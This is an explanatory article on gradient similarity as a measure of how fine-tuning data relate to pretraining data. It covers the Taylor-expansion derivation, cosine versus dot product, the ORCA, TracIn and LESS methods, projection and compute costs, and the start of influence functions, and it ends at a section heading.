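# Gradient similarity between fine-tuning data and pretraining data as a measure of relatedness

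## What does it mean for a fine-tuning task to pull on what pretraining built?

Gradient similarity is a score for how closely two pieces of training data are related for a particular neural network. It compares the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to do better on the first piece with the direction in which they would have to move to do better on the second. Researchers use it to choose training data, to trace a model's behaviour back to the texts it learned from (data attribution), and to judge whether learning one task will help or harm another. When one piece is fine-tuning data and the other is pretraining data, researchers hope the score shows how strongly a new task pulls on what the model has already learned.

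A large language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very broad collection of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training those weights on a much smaller and narrower dataset, such as questions with example answers. Because both stages change the same weights, fine-tuning can damage what the model learned in pretraining. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour among the things that can suffer.

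Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Fine-tuning data often come as a prompt and an answer. In that case, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, averages over only the answer's tokens.

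Increasing one weight slightly changes the loss on the text a little, and the ratio of the change in loss to the change in the weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The per-example gradient is the list of these derivatives for every weight, so in a model with seven billion weights it is a vector with seven billion entries. It points in the direction in which the loss on that text increases fastest. To reduce the loss, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η (eta, the step size) and subtracts the result from the weights, which is all that "pull" means here.

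### What one step does to the other loss

At weights θ, a fine-tuning example has gradient g_F and a pretraining text has gradient g_P. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights to θ − ηg_F. How does this affect L_P, the loss on the pretraining text, which was not used to compute the step?

A Taylor expansion answers this by approximating the loss near θ, first from its slope there and then from how the slope itself changes. For any small displacement d of the weights, L_P changes by g_P · d plus ½ dᵀH_P d, plus smaller terms. H_P is the Hessian of the pretraining text's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, and it describes curvature: how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. Putting −ηg_F in place of d gives

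change in L_P ≈ −η (g_P · g_F) + ½ η² (g_Fᵀ H_P g_F)

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the first term this way and drops the second as negligible for small steps. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* (2026) writes out both terms for the simpler case where the same loss is used to compute the step and measure its effect. In our case, the step comes from one text and the Hessian from the other.

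Suppose a model has only two weights, with a fine-tuning gradient of (3, 4) and a pretraining gradient of (4, 3). The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. With a step size of 0.01, a step on the fine-tuning example lowers the pretraining loss by about 0.24. The same step lowers the fine-tuning loss by about 0.25, so it follows a shared descent direction, one that lowers both losses.

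The gradient cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1. A positive value is called gradient alignment, and a negative one is called gradient conflict.

Suppose the pretraining loss curves upwards with a second derivative of 10 in both directions. The second term is then ½ × 0.0001 × 10 × 25 = 0.0125. It depends on the fine-tuning gradient and the curvature, so it is the same whichever way the pretraining gradient points. The table keeps the fine-tuning gradient at (3, 4) and adds an orthogonal and an opposed pretraining gradient.

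| Pretraining gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Change in pretraining loss, first term only | Change with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 | −0.2275 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.2625 |

For the orthogonal pair, only the curvature term remains, so the pretraining loss rises slightly. The curvature term grows with the square of the step size. For the aligned pair at a step size of 0.1, the first-order term lowers the loss by 2.4 and the curvature term raises it by 1.25. At 0.2, the first-order term lowers it by 4.8 but the curvature term raises it by 5.0, so the step increases the pretraining loss even though the cosine at the start is still 0.96.

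### How far the formula reaches

For a single small step, the first term predicts the change in loss well. Garima and colleagues tested this on a network of about 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step correlated at 0.978.

A first-order model that predicts the effects of small weight changes well can still fail over a whole fine-tuning run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested such a model on language models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They measured the effects of small weight changes directly, instead of multiplying gradients as in the formula above, and tracked the margin between each correct answer and its strongest competitor. At their standard learning rate, predictions for small changes correlated with the outcome at 0.974 to 0.998.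 But five predictions of forgetting based on the same first-order model failed. (Forgetting generally means a rise in loss, or a drop in accuracy, on what the language model had learned before.) In Qwen3-0.6B, losing a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest on which they had validated their predictions.

The formula also describes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight and uses a running average of past and current gradients. Xia and colleagues therefore replace g_F with the update that Adam would make and leave g_P unchanged. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) separates the effect of Adam's stored history from that of the current gradient in three families of language model. As training went on, the history began to lower the probability of answers that the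 model had learned earlier, while the current gradient helped preserve it. A score based on the current gradient alone would miss the history's effect.

### What the score depends on

The dot product is symmetric, so the first term is the same if the step is taken on the pretraining text and the loss is measured on the fine-tuning example. Only the curvature term differs, because it now uses the fine-tuning example's Hessian. The same dot product therefore helps predict both whether the new task will disturb an old text and whether another step on the old text would help with the new task, which people tend to treat as separate questions. Influence functions estimate something slightly different, namely how the model would differ if the old text had counted for slightly more or less in training.

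The score also depends on the weights at which it is measured. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed gradient cosine as a measure of how related two tasks are. They illustrate it with a model that has a single weight θ and two losses, (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases, so the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, between the two minima, lowering one loss raises the other, so the cosine is −1 even though the tasks are the same. Du and colleagues therefore treat the cosine as a local quantity, and a negative value at one step does not guarantee that training on both tasks will give a worse result.

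For fine-tuning, the natural place to measure gradient similarity is the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) at the end of pretraining. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes in one theorem that the model has converged, meaning that the gradients of its different pretraining sources average to zero. If that held exactly, the dot products between the fine-tuning gradient and the sources' gradients would also average to zero, with alignment with some sources cancelling conflict with others. To second order, fine-tuning could then change the average pretraining loss only through curvature, which cannot lower the loss at a minimum. Deep networks rarely converge in practice, as Garima and colleagues point out, but the similarity score is probably still more informative about particular texts, or kinds of text, than about pretraining as a whole.

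Cosines in real models are much lower than the 0.96 in the example. In a model with three billion weights and a standard optimizer, Chen and colleagues measured an average of about 0.45 within the pretraining data, and about 0.22 between the pretraining data and a separate set from a different distribution. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of question-answering datasets that shared neither a task nor a type of answer format, and found an average of −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The two sets of numbers come from different procedures and are not directly comparable, but zero is evidently the baseline for unrelated data, and a cosine that looks small may be far from chance.

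### Why cosine and dot product can disagree

Suppose the two-weight example includes another pretraining text, with gradient (0, 10). Its dot product with (3, 4) is 40 and its cosine is 0.8. It ranks above the text with gradient (4, 3) by dot product (40 against 24) but below it by cosine (0.8 against 0.96). The dot product predicts how much the loss on a text will change, and a long gradient makes that change large even if the directions agree only roughly. The cosine ignores length and measures only how well the directions agree.

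In language models, the length of a gradient depends partly on the length of the text. Xia and colleagues found that the gradient gets shorter as the answer gets longer, which they attribute to averaging over many tokens. Selecting data by dot product therefore heavily favoured short examples and produced markedly worse models, so they switched to the cosine. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports the same negative correlation in LLaMA2-7B at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning.

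*CompassPlay* (2026), which scores candidate training items against a reference gradient, compares the dot product and the cosine directly. In two runs that differed only in the choice of score, the dot-product run was more accurate on unfamiliar problems until about step 160, when the cosine run overtook it. Over steps 150 to 200, the cosine run averaged 48.1% accuracy on those problems, compared with 45.2% for the dot-product run. A single pair of runs is weak evidence. The cosine also isn't the better measure for every purpose, since estimating how much fine-tuning will hurt performance on a given pretraining text requires the gradient's length as well.

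### Components and reuse

The loss measures only the model's output, and the gradient treats the weights as one long list, so neither describes how the model works inside. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules deleted. The old behaviour faded quickly, but the internal information behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A rise in loss on old text is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has destroyed the internal information the model used to predict that text.

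A component is an identifiable part of the network together with its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the main kinds of component in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Attention heads mostly move information between positions in the text and combine it. MLP layers transform the information at each position and often retrieve facts. A single neuron inside an MLP layer can also count as a component.

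One well-studied component is the induction head. In a sequence such as A B C A B, this attention head finds the token that followed the first B and raises the probability that C comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it.

A fine-tuning task reuses what pretraining built when the fine-tuned behaviour depends causally on a component that already performed the same function in the pretrained model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to fill in forms by copying names from a letter. The task reuses an induction head if that head already copied repeated names in ordinary web text and the model now depends on it to fill in the forms.

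Showing that fine-tuning reuses a component requires an intervention, usually ablation, which replaces the component's output with a neutral reference value to measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the component is reused, ablating it must harm the behaviour both before and after fine-tuning. In the example, removing the head should make the pretrained model worse at copying names and the fine-tuned model worse at filling in forms. Harm only to the fine-tuned model would suggest that fine-tuning built something new in the head, while if only the pretrained model got worse, that would suggest that the new behaviour relies on other parts.

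Barez and colleagues recommend two controls for both halves of the test. One is to disable randomly chosen components of the same size, because removing almost anything may do some damage. Another is to check unrelated behaviours, since disabling a component that everything depends on reveals little about this task in particular. A negative result is harder to interpret because models often have redundant pathways, so a behaviour can survive the loss of a component that normally produces it. Even when researchers find a circuit (a set of components that work together), it typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, by the survey's estimate.

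### Two readings of a high score

One reading of a high gradient cosine between a fine-tuning task and a group of pretraining texts is that the task reuses parts of the model that the texts also use. For example, if form-filling and web text both rely on the same copying head, doing better on either means adjusting the same weights in the same way, so their gradients agree. The cosine would then be a way to find out, with little compute, which existing parts of a model a new task builds on, without disabling them one at a time.

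On the other, weaker reading, a high cosine means only that the two losses share a descent direction, so one small step in weight space lowers both, whichever components are responsible. The agreement might come from a single head or be spread across every layer, and the components involved might or might not do the same work for the two kinds of text. The Taylor expansion is the same on either reading because it does not refer to components. They can be considered afterwards, because the whole-model cosine can be reconstructed from dot products computed for each component, as *Select or Project?* (2026) explains.

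Researchers disagree about what gradient similarity measures, but they have mostly argued about what the texts have in common. Kim and colleagues describe one camp that takes a high score as a sign of shared reasoning skills and another that attributes it to surface form. Neither view settles whether the texts rely on the same components of the network. Texts that share only a layout could still depend on the same head to produce it, and texts that require the same skill could use different parts of the network.

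## Which gradients are compared, and how is the score computed?

The worked examples compared one fine-tuning example with one pretraining text, but a real task has hundreds of examples and a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of texts. Anyone computing a score therefore has to decide which gradients to average, at which checkpoint to take them, and how to make them small enough to handle. These decisions can change how the texts rank, and one of them can change a cosine from zero to clearly negative.

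### Why the average pretraining gradient is a poor choice

Comparing a fine-tuning gradient with the average gradient over the whole pretraining corpus works poorly, because pretraining drives that average towards zero. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the texts sum to zero, so their dot products with any fine-tuning gradient also sum to zero. The cosine with the average is then undefined, because its formula divides by the length of the average gradient. The individual gradients can still be long. For example, if two texts have gradients (4, 3) and (−4, −3), the average is zero, but a fine-tuning gradient of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with the first and −0.96 with the second.

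Training doesn't bring language models to an exact minimum of the loss, and it is hard to say how far away they stop. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the gradient computed over the full training set, so the gradient has no sampling noise. Its length hardly decreased in GPT-2, even though training kept making progress, but it did decrease in BERT, an earlier model that learns by filling in masked words.

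Most training logs record only the gradient of the current batch. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, published such a log for a 1.6-billion-weight model. After the warm-up, when most batches had 1,152 sequences, the median length of the gradient was 0.128. That length comes partly from the average gradient and partly from noise due to the choice of sequences. If it were all noise, the gradient of a single sequence would be about √1152 ≈ 34 times as long, or roughly 4.3. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, argues that noise and the scaling of normalization layers do dominate the length of the batch gradient in language models, and does not expect it to reach zero even near a minimum.

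Another reason gradient length is a poor measure of distance from a minimum is that it can depend on the size of the weights. A normalization layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves the output unchanged and halves their gradient. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which therefore lengthens the gradient. Defazio derives that these effects balance when the ratio of gradient length to weight length is √(2λ/η), where λ is the strength of the decay and η is the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a tenfold cut makes this ratio about 3.2 times as large.

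Defazio saw the gradient more than double in length towards the end of training a model with 120 million weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a late rise in a model ten times that size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that gradient lengths are flatter and lower with a schedule that holds the learning rate steady before dropping it, but increase dramatically late in training with strong weight decay.

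The gradients' directions give a little more evidence. If K gradients of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), which is negative. Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.45 within pretraining data, which is far above that, but their average covers the whole run and may not describe its end.

A very small average pretraining gradient is almost as hard to use as a zero gradient. The direction of an estimate from a few thousand texts depends heavily on which texts are in the sample, so a second sample could give the same task a different cosine similarity. Researchers therefore compare the task's gradient with those of single texts or single data sources, or with gradients from earlier checkpoints.

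In *GRAPE*, Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) compare whole sources during pretraining. In one setting with seven sources and six target tasks, they took a batch from each every 100 steps, computed the dot products between source and task gradients, and gave a larger share of the training data to sources whose gradients aligned with those of the slowest-improving tasks. They divided each task's gradient by its loss so that tasks with a high loss would not dominate. The extra work added about 15% to the gradient computations and about 25% to memory. Scoring a few sources takes little compute, but it cannot identify which texts within a source matter.

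### Searching a corpus with a task's gradient

Han and Tsvetkov (2022) started the search for individual pretraining texts in *ORCA*. They wanted to know where a model had learned to do tasks it had not been fine-tuned for. Their model was BERT-large, and one task was to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive.

1. Turn the task into text with a gap. Han and Tsvetkov put "It was", followed by a blank, before each review, and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad".
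2. Compute the task batch gradient, which is the gradient of the task loss over all 25,000 reviews at the pretrained weights.
3. Compute the gradient of each pretraining example and its cosine with the task gradient, and keep the 100 examples with the highest cosines. Each example was one masked token in a passage of 512 tokens, and 0.5% of BERT's pretraining data yielded 3.9 million of them.
4. Continue pretraining the original model on the selected examples.
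5. Recompute the task gradient at the updated weights, search again, add the next 100 examples, and retrain from the original weights on everything selected so far.

Twenty rounds gave 2,000 examples, with repeats allowed, and at most 125 weight updates. Using several rounds matters because the first 100 examples may all push the model the same way, for instance towards one of the two answers. After an update, the task gradient points towards what the model still has to learn.

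In the main version, Han and Tsvetkov recomputed only the task gradient, so from the second round on the cosine compared gradients from two different points in weight space. The Taylor expansion does not justify that comparison, but the mismatch made little difference, since a variant that recomputed both gradients reached almost the same accuracy.

The table shows the model's accuracy after continued training on each kind of selected data. In the second task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

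| Data for continued training | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.50% | 43.70% |
| Random pretraining examples | 71.25% | 42.56% |
| Nearest examples by internal representation | 76.55% | 45.15% |
| ORCA with representations in place of gradients | 75.11% | 43.74% |
| ORCA | 84.33% | 46.06% |

Gradients beat the best alternative by almost eight points on film reviews, but by less than one point on MNLI. Han and Tsvetkov computed the task gradient from the labels of the same reviews they then used to measure accuracy, which inflates the absolute gains, though the representation-based methods used those labels too. When they tuned the prompt on labelled examples beforehand, most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy rose from 87.83% to 88.10% on reviews and fell from 70.19% to 68.61% on MNLI.

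The experiment shows what one more exposure to a text does to a finished model, but not whether the model originally learned the task from that text. Han and Tsvetkov concede that a relevant text might have no further effect if the model had already fitted it closely. They suggested repeating the test at checkpoints throughout pretraining, but did not have the computing power to try it.

A year later, Han, Simig and colleagues applied the method to OPT-6.7B, a next-token prediction model like current language models, in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023). They wanted to find the origin of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They computed the task gradient from 500 prompts per task, each with four worked examples of every possible answer. They then searched 2.5 million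 texts of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of the model's pretraining data, and selected up to 2,000. To save computing power, they computed one gradient, and therefore one score, for each group of four texts.

Continued training on the selected texts beat continued training on random texts by more than one standard deviation on four of the six tasks that had guided the search. Accuracy at spotting spam messages reached 64.7%, against 46.6% with random texts, while accuracy at checking answers about tweets did not improve. Each figure uses the number of search rounds that worked best, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. For most tasks, the selected texts did not improve performance when the prompt contained no worked examples, which suggests that the search had found something specific to in-context learning. Han and colleagues also report that the selected texts were no closer to the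 tasks in subject matter than random ones. They contained more rare tokens, and the earlier parts of a passage helped the model less than usual in predicting what followed.

The task-to-corpus score comes from these two studies. Neither involved fine-tuning, but the task gradient at the pretrained weights is also the gradient of the first fine-tuning step on the same examples, so the cosine applies unchanged to fine-tuning data.

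### Adding up over checkpoints

Garima and colleagues had already proposed a way of taking a model's training history into account, a method they named TracIn. It adds up the first-order change in the loss on a task example F over every training step that used a text P, which estimates how much P reduced that loss in total. Since nobody keeps the weights from every step, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints θ₁ to θ_N and lets each one stand for the part of training around it:

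score(P, F) = η₁ g_P(θ₁) · g_F(θ₁) + … + η_N g_P(θ_N) · g_F(θ_N)

Suppose the dot product is 24 at an early checkpoint, where the learning rate is 0.01, and −30 at the last checkpoint, where the learning rate is 0.001. Multiplying each dot product by its learning rate gives contributions of 0.24 and −0.03, for a total of 0.21. The text therefore helped with the task over the whole run, although a score from the last checkpoint alone would be negative, indicating gradient conflict.

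The sum estimates what a text contributed during pretraining, while the final score estimates how strongly the text and the task affect each other once fine-tuning begins. This makes the final score the better guide to forgetting. The sum also requires checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which few developers release, though Donaghy and colleagues published one for every 100 steps. At an early checkpoint, the model may not be able to do the task at all, so a high dot product with the task gradient may reflect only basic knowledge of the language.

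### LESS

LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, adapts this sum. It first fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each epoch. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. LESS computes gradients only for these matrices, which amount to less than 2% of the model's size in a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights.

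At each checkpoint, Xia and colleagues take the gradient of the target examples and the step the Adam optimizer would make on each candidate. They compress both vectors to 8,192 numbers, compute their cosine similarity, multiply it by the learning rate, and sum over the checkpoints. Leaving out the warm-up made the selection worse.

Using Adam's step in place of the gradient is a form of preconditioning, and it can change the score a lot. Adam divides the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For example, a fine-tuning gradient of (3, 4) and a pretraining gradient of (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0, which indicates that the task and the text are unrelated. Suppose recent gradients have had a typical size of 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. If we ignore Adam's running average of past gradients, the fine-tuning step is proportional to (3, 0.4).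 Its dot product with the pretraining gradient is −10.8 and the cosine is −0.71, which indicates that the task and the text conflict.

Preconditioning also breaks the symmetry of the dot product, because it rescales only the gradient of the text on which the model takes the step. To predict how fine-tuning will affect an old text, one would rescale the fine-tuning gradient using the fine-tuning optimizer's statistics. To find pretraining texts that would help with the task, one would rescale the gradients of those texts, ideally with statistics from pretraining. (Influence functions rescale by curvature instead.)

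LESS has another limitation as a measure of what the model learned in pretraining. Its gradients are taken with respect to the LoRA matrices, which were added after pretraining, so they describe only the changes to the model that those matrices can express.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested how well LESS ranks data. They used it to rank a pool of instruction data by similarity to each of five tasks, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. They did the same with two measures that need less compute, one based on the model's hidden states (its internal activations) and the other on a separate text-embedding model. Only LESS produced a steady rise in loss on the target examples from the nearest band to the farthest. With the other two measures, the farthest band sometimes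 gave the lowest loss.

Accuracy followed the ranking less closely. On four of the five tasks, the nearest band by text embedding produced a more accurate model than the nearest band by LESS, even though the text-embedding band's loss was much higher. When a fixed selection rule was used to choose 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS gave the best accuracy on three tasks. Its advantage shrank as more examples were selected, and random selection often caught up. In a different pool of candidate data, the measures that need less compute matched or beat LESS.

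Nayak and colleagues also found a weakness in LESS's original selection rule, which ranks each candidate by its best match with any target. At small budgets, selecting the nearest candidate to each target example in turn worked better. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a later method by Wang and colleagues that corrects for text length and repeats the selection during training. The survey reports that this method consistently outperforms LESS on general benchmarks.

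For gradient similarity as a measure of relatedness, the result on loss matters more than the result on accuracy. The Taylor expansion predicts changes in loss, and the ranking is accurate for loss. The expansion does not predict whether a lower loss will lead to more correct answers.

### Length and normalisation

A simple model shows how averaging over tokens produces the length bias that led Xia and colleagues to use the cosine. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a shared part, which reflects what the text is about, and noise that is independent from token to token. Averaging over T tokens leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the norm of the noise by √T. If the noise is much larger than the shared part, the gradient of a 16-token text has about eight times the norm of the gradient of a 1,024-token text. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them would reverse the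 bias, since the norm of the noise would then grow with √T.

The cosine removes the gradient's length from the score, but not the noise. In the same model, suppose the shared part has length 1 and points exactly along the task gradient, and the noise in each token has length 10. The text of 16 tokens then has noise of length 2.5 and a cosine of about 0.37, while the text of 1,024 tokens has noise of length 0.31 and a cosine of about 0.95. The cosine ranks the longer text far higher, although both are equally relevant. The real effect should be weaker because tokens in a coherent passage are not independent, but it still favors longer texts, which is the opposite of the bias that the cosine was meant to correct.

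The safest way to keep text length from affecting the scores is to score pieces of equal length, as Han and colleagues did by cutting the corpus into texts of 2,048 tokens. Task answers also vary in length and may be a single word. Averaging their gradients directly gives short answers more weight in the task gradient. Scaling each example's gradient to norm 1 before averaging prevents this.

Normalisation can also be done separately for each weight matrix, by computing one cosine per matrix and averaging the cosines. Each matrix then counts equally, whereas a cosine over all the weights depends mostly on the matrices with the largest gradients. Chen and colleagues normalise each matrix separately in their pretraining method. The average cosine no longer estimates the effect of a step on the loss, because a matrix with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient.

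### Keeping some layers or projecting all of them

Random projection compresses the whole gradient into d numbers. Each number is the sum of all the gradient's entries, with each entry multiplied by a random sign (+1 or −1). Each number has its own set of signs, and the same sets are used for every text. The dot product of two compressed gradients, divided by d, equals the original dot product on average. For two nearly unrelated gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√d.

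Projecting gradients to 8,192 dimensions, as Xia and colleagues do, gives the cosine an error of about 0.011. This hardly matters for a cosine of 0.45, but it does near zero, where Kim and colleagues found that cosines between unrelated datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.008. A single text and a task with a true cosine of 0.01 can't be reliably identified as related or unrelated from their projected gradients. Averaging over many texts reduces the error.

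The alternative is to keep the exact gradient for a few layers or matrices and discard the rest. *Select or Project?* compares the two approaches on a model with 1.2 billion weights, using a retrieval test. The researchers took 988 question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data and had another model paraphrase them. For each paraphrase, they looked for the original among five candidates with similar wording by picking the one whose gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's gradient. In a harder version, the fine-tuned model wrote a new answer to the paraphrased question. To choose which matrices to keep, they started with the one that gave the best retrieval accuracy and repeatedly added the one that improved accuracy most.

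| Gradient used | Paraphrased text | Newly written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best selected matrices | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

In the easier test, the selected matrices held less than 5% of the model's weights. Random projection is designed to preserve the full gradient's similarities and did so almost perfectly, so it also performed poorly on the harder test. The search chose matrices by their accuracy on the same examples that the table reports, so 0.36 is probably an overestimate.

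Selection took about four hours of computing, while projecting to 1% of the original size took about 158 hours. This comparison needs some care because 1% of 1.2 billion is 12 million numbers, over a thousand times as many as LESS keeps.

It is less clear which layers to keep. Earlier work often used only the last ones, whose gradients take the least computation to reach. Yeh and colleagues, cited in *Select or Project?*, found that this works poorly for language models because of a cancellation effect. The later layers handle patterns that many texts share, so their gradients give some training examples large positive scores and others large negative scores, which mostly cancel out. Yeh and colleagues recommended using the word embeddings, the model's first layer, instead. The retrieval test only partly supports this recommendation, because when the model wrote new answers, both the first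 and the last layers did better than the middle ones.

*LESSER* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It replaces the gradients in LESS with those of the output layer alone and keeps the rest of the procedure. On Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave nearly identical results on a test of school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though LESS did better elsewhere. Choosing useful training data may require less detailed gradient information than tracing an answer to one particular example.

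Which weights to include depends on the purpose of the score. Gradients from a few well-chosen matrices seem to work better than the whole gradient for finding the source of a particular answer. Estimating whether fine-tuning will raise the loss on a pretraining text requires the dot product over every weight that fine-tuning changes. Projection approximates this full dot product, whereas discarding layers omits some of its terms.

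### A score for a whole corpus, and its cost

The pseudocode below scores the sources in a corpus against one task at a single checkpoint. It uses exact gradients without preconditioning and adds up the dot product one weight matrix at a time.

```
input:  weights θ at the end of pretraining
        task examples F, each a prompt and an answer
        corpus sample P, cut into windows of 2,048 tokens

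t = 0
for each example f in F:
    g = gradient at θ of the mean loss on the answer tokens of f
    t = t + g / length(g)
t = t / length(t)

for each window p in P:
    dot = 0
    square = 0
    for each weight matrix W, during the backward pass:
        g_W    = gradient at θ of the mean loss on p, for W only
        dot    = dot + t_W · g_W
        square = square + g_W · g_W
        discard g_W
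    cosine[p] = dot / sqrt(square)

for each source s in the corpus:
    score[s] = mean of cosine[p] over the windows p from s
```

Running the same loop on an unrelated task gives a baseline for judging whether a small cosine is meaningful. Keeping a separate total for each matrix adds almost no overhead and lets one check later where in the model the gradients agree. To follow ORCA, one would take the windows with the highest cosines, train briefly on them, recompute t and repeat.

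These rough estimates of storage and computing time are for a model with seven billion weights and a sample of 2.5 million windows, as many as Han and colleagues searched. A gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry takes four bytes at 32-bit precision. A forward and backward pass takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The time estimate assumes that an Nvidia H100 processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

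| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Weights at 16-bit precision | 14 GB |
| One full gradient at 32-bit precision | 28 GB |
| Full gradients of all 2.5 million windows | 70 million GB |
| The same gradients projected to 8,192 numbers each, at 16-bit precision | 41 GB |
| Cosines for one task | 10 MB |
| Forward and backward passes over the sample | 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 150 processor-hours |

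Scoring one task does not require storing every gradient, which would be infeasible. The processor holds the weights and the task gradient, which together take 42 GB, plus the activations and one matrix's gradient at a time. The running time would probably exceed the estimate, because computing a separate gradient for each window uses the hardware less efficiently than ordinary training. Adam preconditioning would need another 28 GB for the optimizer's statistics, and summing over several checkpoints multiplies the running time by the number of checkpoints. Scoring every text in the corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining the model on it once.

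Projection is worthwhile when researchers expect to score many tasks against the same corpus, because they can store the compressed gradients and reuse them. However, projecting a full gradient of seven billion entries to 8,192 numbers with a dense random matrix takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per window, more than the 8.6 × 10¹³ needed to compute the gradient. LoRA gradients are at most 2% as long, so projecting them adds only about 3% to the computation, which explains why LESS combines LoRA with projection.

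The dot product can be estimated without computing each text's gradient. The loss on the text is measured twice, first with the weights moved a tiny distance ε along the task gradient, then with them moved ε in the opposite direction from their original values. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 2ε approximates the dot product of the text's gradient with the task gradient scaled to length 1. This takes two forward passes per text, about two thirds of the computation of a forward and a backward pass. It cannot give a cosine, because the length of the text's gradient remains unknown, and rounding errors can be larger than the small difference between the two losses.

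Another way to save compute is to calculate the scores with a smaller model. Xia and colleagues found that data selected with a small model's gradients also improved larger models, including models from other families, so a small model is a reasonable tool for choosing data. Using one to study forgetting in a larger model is riskier, because the larger model may store what it learned from the same texts in different weights.

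## What do influence functions add to a plain cosine?

A gradient dot product estimates how a small training step on one text would change the loss on another. During training, though, when one text moves the weights, the losses on other texts rise, and their gradients push the weights back. An influence function accounts for this by estimating where the weights would settle if one text counted for slightly more. It uses the curvature of the average training loss to measure how strongly the other texts push back.

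Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

### Giving one text slightly more weight

Suppose training has reached the weights θ* that minimize J, the average loss over all N training texts. We then add to J the loss on one pretraining text P, multiplied by a small number ε. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of P, and setting it to −1/N removes P. The weights that minimize this new sum, θ*(ε), are slightly different for each ε. The derivation finds how fast θ*(ε) changes as ε increases from zero.

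1. At the new lowest point, the total gradient is zero: ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε g_P(θ*(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. When the weights move, the gradient of J changes by H times the movement, where H is the Hessian of J. This gives H (dθ*/dε) + g_P = 0.
3. Solve for the movement: dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ g_P.
4. Multiply by the gradient of a task example F to get the effect on the task loss: dL_F/dε = −g_Fᵀ H⁻¹ g_P.

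The inverse Hessian enters in step 3, where the pull of P balances the resistance of the other texts. Suppose a model has a single weight, P has a gradient of 1, and J has a curvature of 100. P pulls with strength ε, and the resistance grows by 100 for each unit the weight moves, so the two balance when the weight has moved by ε/100. If the curvature were 1, the weight would move by ε.

The influence score is usually written without the minus sign, as g_Fᵀ H⁻¹ g_P, so that a positive score means more weight on P would lower the task loss. Setting H to the identity matrix reduces the score to the plain dot product, g_F · g_P. The dot product is therefore an influence score for a model whose training loss has the same curvature in every direction.

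### When curvature reverses a ranking

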